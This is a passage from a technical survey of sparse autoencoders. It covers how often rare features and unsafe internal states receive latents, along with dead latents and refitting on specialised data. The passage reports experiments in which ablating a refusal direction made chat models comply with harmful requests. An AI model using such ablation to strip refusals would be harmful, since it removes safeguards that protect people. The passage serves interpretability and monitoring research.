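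The random versions of TopK also performed nearly as well as the ordinary TopK SAE on real activations. The paper concludes that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup. That may be true, but these tests don't measure how many true features an SAE recovers, so they can't show whether TopK recovers more of them in a real model.

### Features outside the dictionary

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test SAE benchmarks on 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each. Chanin assumed that the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and treated the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary.

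One common benchmark, *sparse probing*, trains a classifier on a few latents to predict whether a feature is present. Chanin compared how this benchmark and MCC rank SAEs, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With four latents per classifier, the correlation was 0.76 for features in the dictionary and 0.23 for features outside it. With one latent, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.01. An SAE that represents common features better is therefore not reliably better for detecting features outside its dictionary.

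This depends on how often features fire. With 16 latents per classifier, the correlation for outside features was 0.19 in the original data. It was about 0.73 in a version where every feature fires 1.5 times as often, but that figure comes from only nine SAEs, including a perfect one and three deliberately damaged ones. Chanin suggests that a classifier can detect outside features through correlated latents in the dictionary when those features fire often enough.

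Sparse probing scores also don't reflect how rare a feature is, because half of the test examples contain it. With probes that used 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on features in the dictionary, even though the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A detector with a 1% false positive rate and a 1% false negative rate would score very well on this test. On ordinary data, for a feature that fires at one position in 2,000, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct detection.

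Another benchmark, *spurious correlation removal*, trains a classifier on two features that occur together, then removes the latents linked to one of them. It could not test the outside features because Chanin required at least 100 examples in which both features occur, out of 60,000 activations, and the outside features never reached that number. The benchmark was unreliable even for common features, and a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

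### From one in 2,000 to one in a million

Every synthetic model here assumes that a feature is a single direction whose contribution adds to the others. SAEs make the same assumption, so their failures are hard to attribute to the data. Their successes are less informative, because real networks may represent some things as curves or in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly they overlap and depend on each other, so the synthetic models' settings are partly guesses.

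The frequencies matter most for unsafe states. A feature that fires once in a million positions is 500 times rarer than the rarest one in SynthSAEBench. In a run of 200 million activations, it would appear about 200 times, compared with 100,000 times for the SynthSAEBench feature. It would take 100 billion activations for it to appear 100,000 times. The odd state in the refund network, at one in 100,000, would appear about 2,000 times in the 200-million-activation run.

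Vafaii and colleagues did not test BeFOND on one-in-a-million synthetic features either. The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench appears about once per training batch on average, while a one-in-a-million feature would appear in about one batch in 490.

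## Which concepts receive a latent in real models

Researchers can't repeat the synthetic tests on a real language model, but they can pick concepts that the model can clearly use and look for a latent for each one. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that is now several generations old. They found latents for nearly all the common concepts but not for most of the rare ones. This count can't show that rarity was the cause, and experiments that refit an SAE on different data give stronger evidence.

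### Looking for a concept's latent

Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater decided whether any explanation singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman didn't qualify, but one about mid-20th-century physicists and "especially" Feynman barely qualified.

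When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In their widest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs and none for the other 13 or so. They take this as evidence that the model contains many more features than their SAEs captured. The true share could be somewhat above 60%, because the search covered only the five latents that fired most strongly.

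They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They picked concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and estimated how common each was by searching for the name in text similar to the SAEs' training data, though this still overcounts a few, such as "lead". In all four categories, more common concepts were more likely to have a latent, and wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts.

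For each SAE, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | About 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| About 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| About 34 million | 65% | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

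The widest SAE performed like one with 12 million latents because its other 22 million never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Better training might have prevented this.

The threshold is gradual, so some concepts above it have no latent and some below it have one. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the results for the three SAEs fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

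They suggest that Zipf's law may explain the pattern. If concepts follow it as words do, and receive latents in order from most to least frequent, the rarest concept covered by *N* latents has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. This explains the slope but not why the threshold is so close to 1/*N* itself.

The frequencies also cover only names. Many of the country latents fire on descriptions of a country as well as its name, so a latent may fire considerably more often than the name appears. A threshold based on firing frequency would then be higher than the one in the table.

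### Once in a billion tokens

If the pattern continues, an SAE would need roughly a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as the widest SAE had. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in that SAE, the total width would have to be nearly 3 billion.

Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of features. If it needed 1,000 examples, learning a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens.

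These frequencies are per token, so a state that occurs once per document is much rarer by this measure than it is per document. Suppose the refund network were a language model, each input had 100 tokens, and the odd state occurred at one token of the odd request. A state found in one request in 100,000 would then occur at one token in 10 million. By the rule above, the widest SAE would have slightly better than an even chance of having a latent for it, and the narrowest probably wouldn't have one. This assumes that internal states follow the same rule as the names of fruits and cities, which Templeton and colleagues didn't test.

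Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion is also a long extrapolation from three SAEs. One latent for San Francisco in the narrowest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the widest. If common concepts keep splitting like this, rare ones will get fewer of the new latents than the rule predicts. Michaud and colleagues raise the same concern about features with a continuous range of values. But some of the added latents did represent new concepts. The two wider SAEs had a group of latents for earthquakes, and none of the nearby latents in the narrowest SAE seemed related to earthquakes.

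### What a missing latent leaves open

Templeton and colleagues warn that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the rebuilt activation. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. An analyst looking for New York City could find that combination, but someone reading the latents one at a time would see only two general geographical categories.

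They also point out that the SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's own pretraining data. A rare element might have no latent because the SAE had too few examples of it, or because the model had learned little about it and had no clear feature for it. The model could list all the boroughs, which is evidence against the second explanation in their case. But a model can produce a name without having a separate direction for it in the one layer the SAEs covered.

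### Bird photographs with labels

Human labels are another way to check whether an SAE captures a concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs that annotators had labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. They fitted SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents to the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

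For each attribute, they looked for the latent whose firings best matched the labels. They also built small groups, starting with that latent and adding whichever one best covered the photographs the group still missed. A group counted as active if any of its latents fired. In every SAE design they tried, groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents. In one SAE, when they allowed up to 20 latents per attribute, half of the attributes used five or fewer. This supports the first warning from the Claude study, since many attributes without a good latent of their own could still be partly recovered from a few others.

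But even the groups scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so the image models evidently represented more about the attributes than the SAEs' latents captured.

Adding latents didn't always help. With CLIP, one of the four designs matched the bird labels best at 256 latents and another at 512. A larger dictionary offers more chances for an accidental match, and matching scores rose with width even for an untrained SAE. Klotz and colleagues subtracted this effect and added a second test. They edited photographs to change one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. For TopK SAEs, the matching score rose up to a width of 2,048, but the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. A latent that matches a concept's labels may therefore be responding to something that appears alongside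 the concept.

In one case, Klotz and colleagues matched a rare attribute, purple underparts, to a group of up to three latents in a TopK SAE with 256 latents. None of the four photographs that activated the group most showed purple underparts. The researchers attribute this to the small number of examples.

This is a single case, and the SAE had fewer latents than there were attributes, so some attributes had to share a latent or have none. It's also unclear whether CLIP itself represents purple underparts, because the comparison with linear probes averages over all attributes. Another example from the same SAE suggests that it can capture a colour without its location. For orange upperparts, three of the top four photographs showed birds with orange on their underparts instead.

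### Another seed, another dictionary

A concept that is missing from one SAE might be present in another trained on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. The paper reports that latents differed between seeds in three language models. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

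So another run may miss different boroughs from those that lack a latent in Templeton and colleagues' SAE. Five runs would find a concept 97% of the time if each had an independent 50% chance of giving it a latent, but real runs aren't independent because the same data favours the same common concepts each time. The overall figure of 30% also doesn't show whether the latents that recur are the ones for common concepts.

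Smaller dictionaries seem to agree more across seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares seeds for Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. With about 3,000 latents, of which about 32 were active at a time, the average similarity between matched latents from different seeds was 0.82 for SAEs with a sparsity penalty, 0.78 for TopK and 0.67 for Matryoshka. The 30% is a share of recurring latents, so these averages can't be compared directly with it. Here too, TopK depended slightly more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty did.

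Different training runs may learn different latents partly because training stops too early. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers three language models and four SAE designs, the latents from different runs keep becoming substantially more alike as training data increases. Measures of SAE performance follow a different pattern, so good scores don't guarantee that the set of latents has settled. Rare features take longer to learn, so they could easily be among those still changing.

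### Same model, different text

Concepts differ in many ways besides frequency, so comparing counts across concepts does not isolate the effect of frequency. An experiment can avoid comparing different concepts by keeping the model and the concept fixed and changing only the text used to fit the SAE.

Refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests, is a useful case because it is easy to measure. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, mention that SAEs fitted to chat data encode features for refusal, while SAEs fitted to pretraining text do not. The original experiment compared two SAEs fitted to the middle layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. One was trained on web text and the other on conversations between people and chatbots. Both datasets had the same chat formatting,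 so formatting couldn't explain a difference.

The researchers found the direction the model uses for refusal by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They checked how well each SAE could rebuild this direction from a few latents. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

The chat SAE's best latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest latent in the web-text SAE seemed to respond to harm in general and often fired on words such as "bomb". Removing the chat latent's direction from the model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests slightly more often than removing the refusal direction did. Removing the web-text latent's direction was less effective.

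The researchers suspect that harmful requests are too rare in web text to get one of the 32,768 latents, while text about harm is common enough. They didn't measure either frequency. The web-text dictionary had a latent for text about harm but none for harmful requests, so an analyst reading it would have found a plausible "harm" latent and might not have noticed that anything was missing.

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model when SAEs were used to rebuild the refusal direction of Qwen's chat model. An SAE fitted on conversations to the base model (the version from before chat training) rebuilt this direction better than an SAE fitted on web text to the chat model itself.

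The chat SAE explained 81% of the variance on conversations but only 74% on web text, while the web-text SAE explained 75% on conversations and 81% on web text. With a fixed number of latents, covering one kind of text better seems to mean covering another less well.

The experiment used one small model and one SAE per condition. Latents vary a lot with the seed, so a difference in a single latent could be partly due to chance. But the pattern was the same in both versions of the model, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

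### Retrieving more of the rare text

*Decoding Dark Matter* tries to get rare concepts into a dictionary without making it wider. Its Specialized SAEs start as ordinary SAEs trained on general text. The researcher then supplies a small *seed dataset* about a chosen subject, searches a large general corpus for similar passages, and continues training the SAE on those passages.

In the main experiment, the seed dataset was 9,200 tokens from physics papers. The search returned 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, the general corpus already used to train the SAE, and physics made up a far larger share of these tokens than of the full corpus. The SAE had 16,384 latents and covered one layer of the small language model Gemma 2B.

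The best simple search method turned passages into vectors and picked those closest to the seed text. A keyword search did worse, especially on a test set of physics instructions that differed in style from the papers. Ranking passages by how much they would influence the SAE's loss on the seed text improved results slightly more. With the same number of active latents, SAEs trained on retrieved passages interfered less with the model's predictions about physics than one trained further on the full corpus.

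To measure coverage of rare concepts, the paper counts a token as covered if it is one of the ten output tokens that at least one latent makes most likely. At about 100 active latents per activation, the Specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than the SAE trained further on the full corpus. Many of the rare tokens it covered were physics terms. This measure is indirect because a latent can raise the probability of a word without representing the concept behind it.

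The paper's most quoted number, a 12.5-point gain in accuracy, comes from a separate experiment with a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier can rely on gender alone. The latents most responsible for this shortcut are removed, and the classifier is then tested on all four combinations of gender and profession. For the Specialized SAEs, five example biographies were used to retrieve 8 million tokens. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

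| SAEs | Width | Accuracy after removing latents | Accuracy after also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

At full width, retraining the classifier reduces the advantage of specialization to half a point. The advantage remains large when the general SAEs keep only 4,096 of their latents, so specialization seems to help most when latents are scarce. But gender isn't a rare concept, and the experiment is weaker evidence that focused SAEs recover rare features than that they allow more precise editing.

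### Putting weight on the worst errors

The ordinary loss favours common features even within the retrieved text. *Decoding Dark Matter* therefore also tries a *tilted loss*, which gives more weight to activations that the SAE rebuilds badly. If *L<sub>i</sub>* is the ordinary loss on activation *i* and a batch contains *N* activations, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

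This approaches the ordinary average as the tilt *t* approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as *t* grows. During training, each activation gets a weight proportional to *e<sup>tL<sub>i</sub></sup>*.

If a batch has 999 activations with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 10, the high-loss activation has 0.1% of the weight under the ordinary average. With *t* = 1, it has 89%, and the loss for the batch rises from about 1.01 to about 3.2.

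The paper first tested this on a tiny language model, with an SAE of 64 latents and a tilt of a billion, so that training effectively minimized the worst error in each batch. Errors on rare tokens fell, and the average error rose slightly. With the tilted loss, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens the physics SAEs covered, and this share increased with the tilt. The latents also became broader, which the paper describes as catching more but giving less precise control. Training can be slower and less stable with a large tilt.

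However, the tilted loss weights activations by the size of their error, not by how rare the state is. In the toy SAE for the refund network, the odd request's loss is only about 0.06 higher than an ordinary request's. The tilt would have to be about 184 for one odd request to have as much weight as 99,999 ordinary ones, and any noisy activation with a larger error would get even more weight. The tilt also can't help with most batches, because they contain no odd request.

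### A dictionary for medicine

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, a set of general SAEs that Google trained on activations from the same Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance, and their reconstruction error had less linear structure.

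The medical SAE's latents were also more specific, including ones for infectious mononucleosis, femur fractures and the sense of taste. On similar text, a general SAE had latents for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". O'Neill and colleagues argue that an SAE has a fixed number of latents, and that general training uses them up on such frequent patterns.

Their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. They didn't count which medical concepts had a latent, and in the synthetic tests SAEs could explain most of the variance while recovering few of the true features. Better scores on medicine also don't imply an overall improvement, since each SAE in the Qwen experiment was better on its own kind of text and worse on the other.

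### From correlation to cause

In the Claude study, a concept that was rare in the SAE's data was usually rare in the model's data too. The refitting experiments separate these two factors by holding the model fixed. Both Qwen SAEs were fitted to the same chat model, so the model's knowledge of refusal was the same in both cases. The physics SAEs shared a model and a starting dictionary, so any difference between their latents had to come from the SAEs' later training. At least for refusal and physics, then, the text used to fit an SAE affects which concepts it covers.

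It's less certain that frequency alone is responsible. Conversations differ from web text in vocabulary, length and subject, and retrieved physics passages share more than the word frequencies that the paper counts. None of these experiments raised one concept's frequency in steps while keeping the rest of the data fixed. Still, the counts, the experiments and the allocation model from the mathematical section all suggest that frequency affects which concepts receive a latent, and I know of no obvious alternative that explains all three.

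### Knowing what to look for

All of these remedies start from data or a subject that someone has already chosen. The refusal experiment relied on requests already labelled harmful or harmless, the physics SAE on a sample of physics papers, and the medical SAEs on a decision to study medicine. *Decoding Dark Matter* acknowledges that an unrepresentative seed dataset can produce an SAE that misses the relevant concepts. For the refund network, an analyst who had a few odd requests could search the logs for similar ones and refit the SAE, but a search based on ordinary refund requests would mostly return more of them.

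Like the tilted loss, choosing training data for its diversity doesn't require a named target. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that diversity-based sampling shifts training towards activations with large norms and often makes latents easier to explain, while random sampling better preserves reconstruction. Diversity-based sampling could favour an unknown rare state if that state produced unusually large activations. The odd refund request does not, since its activation has a norm only about 14% larger than that of an ordinary request.

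### Old dictionaries on new models

Although the fitting data can matter a lot, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that SAEs fitted to base models on general text mostly still work on chat models, at least by the usual measure. They fitted TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents to six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text for each SAE. Switching to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. The Qwen SAEs lost very little, possibly because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

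Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. They call this *feature drift*. On tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed substantially, the SAEs still captured much of the difference, but with largely different sets of active latents.

This result doesn't conflict with the Qwen refusal experiment, because the two measure different things. Average reconstruction can stay good even when a particular state has no latent of its own. Galichin and colleagues' own test of refusal on Gemma 2 2B shows this. They selected the latents that fired more on harmful requests than on harmless ones in the chat model and combined them to rebuild the refusal direction. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with that direction. With 64 latents the similarity reached 0.51, which leaves about 74%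 of the direction's squared length unexplained.

Removing the imperfect version from the chat model's activations still reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it on harmless requests made the model refuse about half the time. So the base model's dictionary contained much of what matters for refusal, spread over dozens of latents.

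An analyst would have had trouble finding it there without labelled requests. Galichin and colleagues also selected the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the base model, and only 5 of them were among the 64 selected from the chat model. An analyst using labels written from the base model's behaviour would therefore have looked mostly at the wrong latents.

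## Dead and rarely firing latents

In the widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million latents were alive and 22 million were dead. A dead latent is unused capacity rather than a lost state in itself, since it may never have matched anything in the network. The live latents still have to cover the same features, and rare features are the most likely to be left without a latent.

By the rule from the Claude study, a concept that appears about once in 12 million tokens has an even chance of having a latent. Reviving all 22 million dead latents would extend this to concepts that appear about once in 34 million tokens, but a concept that appears once in 100 million would probably still have no latent.

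Latents that fire very rarely are harder to judge. A latent may fire only once in ten million tokens because it detects something that rare, or because training left it in a useless position. Both kinds look dead in a short sample, and they can't be distinguished by how often they fire.

### How a latent dies

A latent that never fires gets no gradient on its encoder weights, so it can't recover on its own. It can get stuck in two ways. Its *pre-activation*, the number the encoder computes before ReLU or TopK, may be negative on every input, so ReLU always sets it to zero. In a TopK SAE, the pre-activation may instead be positive but never among the *k* largest.

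*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares TopK SAEs trained with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. A latent counted as dead if it never fired on 100,000 held-out examples. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, a language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. In ESM3, another protein model, the share was over 80% in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

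They traced the difference to dimensions of the activation that have a large and nearly constant value on every input. If **μ** is the mean activation and **w**<sub>*i*</sub> holds the encoder weights of latent *i*, the pre-activation at the start of training is

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. Even before training begins, a latent with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension has about 10 added to its pre-activation and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 has about 10 subtracted and never fires.

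Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ = ‖**μ**‖/‖**σ**‖, where **σ** lists the standard deviation of each dimension. With random starting weights, the share of latents that ReLU silences on all *N* test samples is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. In a TopK SAE with *n* latents, a latent also has to get into the top *k* at least once, which raises the dead share to about

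$$\Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

For AlphaFold3, γ is about 15. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, the formulas predict that 39% of latents are dead with ReLU alone and 98% with TopK, which matches the 98% that Simon and colleagues found at the start of training. Across 454 model-layer combinations, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. On some layers the ReLU formula predicts slightly too many dead latents, because a few extreme activations are large enough to activate latents that would otherwise never fire.

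Some dead latents recover during training. Those that are dead because they fall outside the top *k* usually recover within about 200,000 steps, as the latents ranked above them shrink. Latents with negative pre-activations recover only after the SAE's bias has learned the mean activation, which takes much longer. On synthetic data with γ at 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50% to 70% of the way to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

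The remedy is to start the bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant term. This *mean-centering* cut the initial dead share from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. Simon and colleagues then counted how many of 187 known protein concepts had at least one latent in ESM3 with an F1 score above 0.7:

| Width | Without mean-centering | With mean-centering |
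|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest mean-centered SAE covered more concepts than an ordinary SAE four times as wide. This is good evidence that dead latents reduce the number of concepts an SAE covers, but it doesn't show that the recovered concepts were rare. The researchers had picked the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because latents in a related model already detected them moderately well. In their synthetic data, every feature was equally common.

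Mean-centering failed on Evo1, a DNA model, where about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, so latents aligned with those four are always selected over the others. *Whitening*, which rescales all the components to equal variance, eliminated these dead latents. It might also help with a rare state that shifts activations slightly in a direction where they hardly vary, which PCA tends to discard, but it would amplify noise in that direction too.

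Outlier dimensions may not explain the 22 million dead latents in the Claude SAE. This study used small language models, and Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs with no dead latents on all of them. Those SAEs had 8,192 latents, and other researchers have found that wider SAEs have a larger share of dead latents.

### Resampling

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, fitted SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to a language model with a single layer, using 8 billion activations. To put dead latents back to work, they *resampled* them at four points in the first tenth of training:

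1. Find every latent that hasn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Use that input's activation, scaled to length 1, as the latent's new dictionary entry, and point the encoder weakly in the same direction.

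Squaring the loss favours activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly, which gives rare states a better chance than ordinary training does. Suppose a state occurs at one position in 100,000 and has ten times the usual loss. The 819,200 inputs would contain about eight examples of it, each 100 times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary input. Each dead latent would then have a 0.1% chance of being assigned one of these examples, so about one in 1,000 dead latents would be. If the state occurs once in 100 million positions, there is a 99% chance that the inputs don't contain it.

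When a rare input is chosen to replace a dead latent, the new latent is not yet specific to that input, because it copies the whole activation instead of the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the refund network, the odd request's activation has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the ordinary one, so a latent copied from it would also fire on ordinary requests until training separated the two.

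### Training dead latents on the error

Later methods train dead latents on the reconstruction error. In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and Templeton describe *ghost gradients*, an extra loss term that trains dead latents to predict the current error. For these latents, the method replaces ReLU with an exponential function, so even a negative pre-activation produces a gradient. With resampling alone, more than half the latents in a very large SAE could easily be dead. Ghost gradients left very few dead latents but took roughly twice as much compute.

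*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025; first released in 2024) uses a similar *auxiliary loss*, which trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the SAE's error. It also starts each latent's encoder in the same direction as its dictionary entry. Up to 90% of latents died without such measures, but with both, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

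*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) still uses the auxiliary loss, applying it to SAEs with 9,216 latents for text embeddings used in medical search. The share of dead latents fell from 29% to 0.4% with 64 latents active at a time, and from 14% to 2% with 128 active. But the loss gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly prevents more latents from dying during training, and on ESM3 about 25% of latents stayed dead.

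Both methods give rare states as little weight as the ordinary loss does, so revived latents will tend to learn whatever common structure remains in the error. A low share of dead latents doesn't show which features the revived latents learned.

Anthropic soon gave up both resampling and ghost gradients. It reported on its interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that a bug had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and that fixing it made the loss worse. By April 2024, Anthropic had changed other parts of training, including the sparsity penalty, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead without either method. These SAEs had at most a few million latents, far fewer than the Claude SAE in which most latents died.

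Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) adds a small penalty whenever a latent doesn't fire. It also sets the starting biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation. In an SAE with 34 million latents, each latent would initially fire on about one activation in 3,400. That keeps latents alive early on, but a latent for a very rare state would have to start firing thousands of times less often during training.

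### Aligned training

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) try to prevent dead latents by constraining the weights an SAE can learn. For each latent, they compute an *alignment score*, the inner product of its encoder weights and its dictionary entry. If a single latent reconstructs an activation perfectly without biases, its score must be 1. In several published SAEs, many latents scored close to 1, but a second group scored close to 0.

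Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every latent. This cut the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero in SAEs with 4,096 latents on two language models, and it improved reconstruction. It also worked for TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, and it made SAEs trained from different random seeds more alike.

Brzozowski and Chung didn't test rare features. They trained most of their SAEs on 50 million tokens, and a state that occurs once in 100 million tokens would more likely than not be missing from a sample of that size.

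### The ultralow density cluster

Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent fired and found two separate groups in many of their SAEs. In one example, the first group peaked at a frequency of about one in 100,000 and the second at about one in 10 million. They called the second group the *ultralow density cluster*. They could make sense of almost all the latents in the first group but almost none in the second.

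They concluded that the cluster was probably an artifact of SAE training. More of these latents died with longer training, which suggests that many were already dying. They would die slowly, because a latent's weights change mainly when it fires, and a dying latent fires less and less often. A latent's bias and the inner product of its encoder and dictionary entry also separated the two groups, even where their firing frequencies overlapped.

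Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. More than half of the latents fired at fewer than one in 10,000 positions. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Detectors for different rare concepts wouldn't share a direction and fire together like this. But the same direction appeared with another random seed, so Nanda suspected that it reflected something real in the model, though he couldn't say what.

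Synthetic data give clearer evidence that a rarely firing latent can be useless. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some apparently dead latents in their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did fire, though very rarely. Even the rarest feature in their data appears about 500 times in a million samples, so these latents can't have reliably detected any feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the SAEs had settled into poor solutions. Adapting the auxiliary loss to Matryoshka SAEs reduced the number of such latents.

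This evidence doesn't show that rare latents in general are meaningless. Bricken and colleagues called their judgement anecdotal. Their visualizations used 100 million tokens, and a latent from the middle of the cluster would fire only about ten times in that many tokens, so a person would have had few examples to judge it by. They also kept finding rarer features as they made the SAEs wider, which they took as a sign that they hadn't found all the features in the model.

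Firing frequency is also a poor guide to whether high-frequency latents are meaningful. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost none of the high-frequency latents examined in a protein model had a clear interpretation, and that the search then moved to less frequent ones. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that in language models, latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens can be meaningful.

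The alignment score may be a better way to identify useless latents. Brzozowski and Chung found a correlation of 0.65 between a latent's score and how closely a latent in another SAE matched it. The score's correlation with how well a language model could explain the latent was weaker, at 0.32. A rare latent with a score near 1 is therefore worth examining before discarding. Aligned training gives every latent the same score, so the score can't distinguish latents in SAEs trained that way.

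### Filtering by frequency

Researchers often drop rare latents before they study the rest. Barez and colleagues count latents that fire "extremely rarely" as dead. They give 0.01% of inputs as an example threshold but say it should depend on the situation. At that threshold, at least 9 million of the 12 million alive latents in the widest Claude SAE would count as dead, because fewer than 300 latents fire on an average token, so at most 3 million can each fire on 0.01% of tokens or more.

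Other cut-offs are practical. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for rewriting text so that it activates a chosen latent, leaves out latents that fire on fewer than 0.001% of tokens because their results could be hard to interpret. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether latents fire on new text that resembles their known examples. It requires at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one in 133,000, and also drops latents that often fail to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Its two filters together excluded 51% of latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. If the extra latents in wider SAEs mainly represent rarer features, such filters remove many of them.

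These are reasonable choices for a benchmark, but the scores describe only the more common latents. Labelling only the most frequent latents limits a dictionary in a similar way. If an analyst labelled the million most frequent latents in the widest Claude SAE, 11 million alive ones would have no description, and if one of those triggered a warning, the reader wouldn't know what it meant.

Whether a latent looks dead also depends on the text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ran an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens. With the text split into passages of 256 tokens, an average of 15% of latents never fired. This fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1% with short passages from a dataset closer to the SAE's training data. Most of the latents that were silent in the first test can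 therefore fire on other input.

### A state seen once in 100 million tokens

Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for a state that occurs once in 100 million tokens, and that a researcher counts a latent as dead after 10 million silent tokens, as Gao and colleagues do. If occurrences are independent, the chance that a window contains none is

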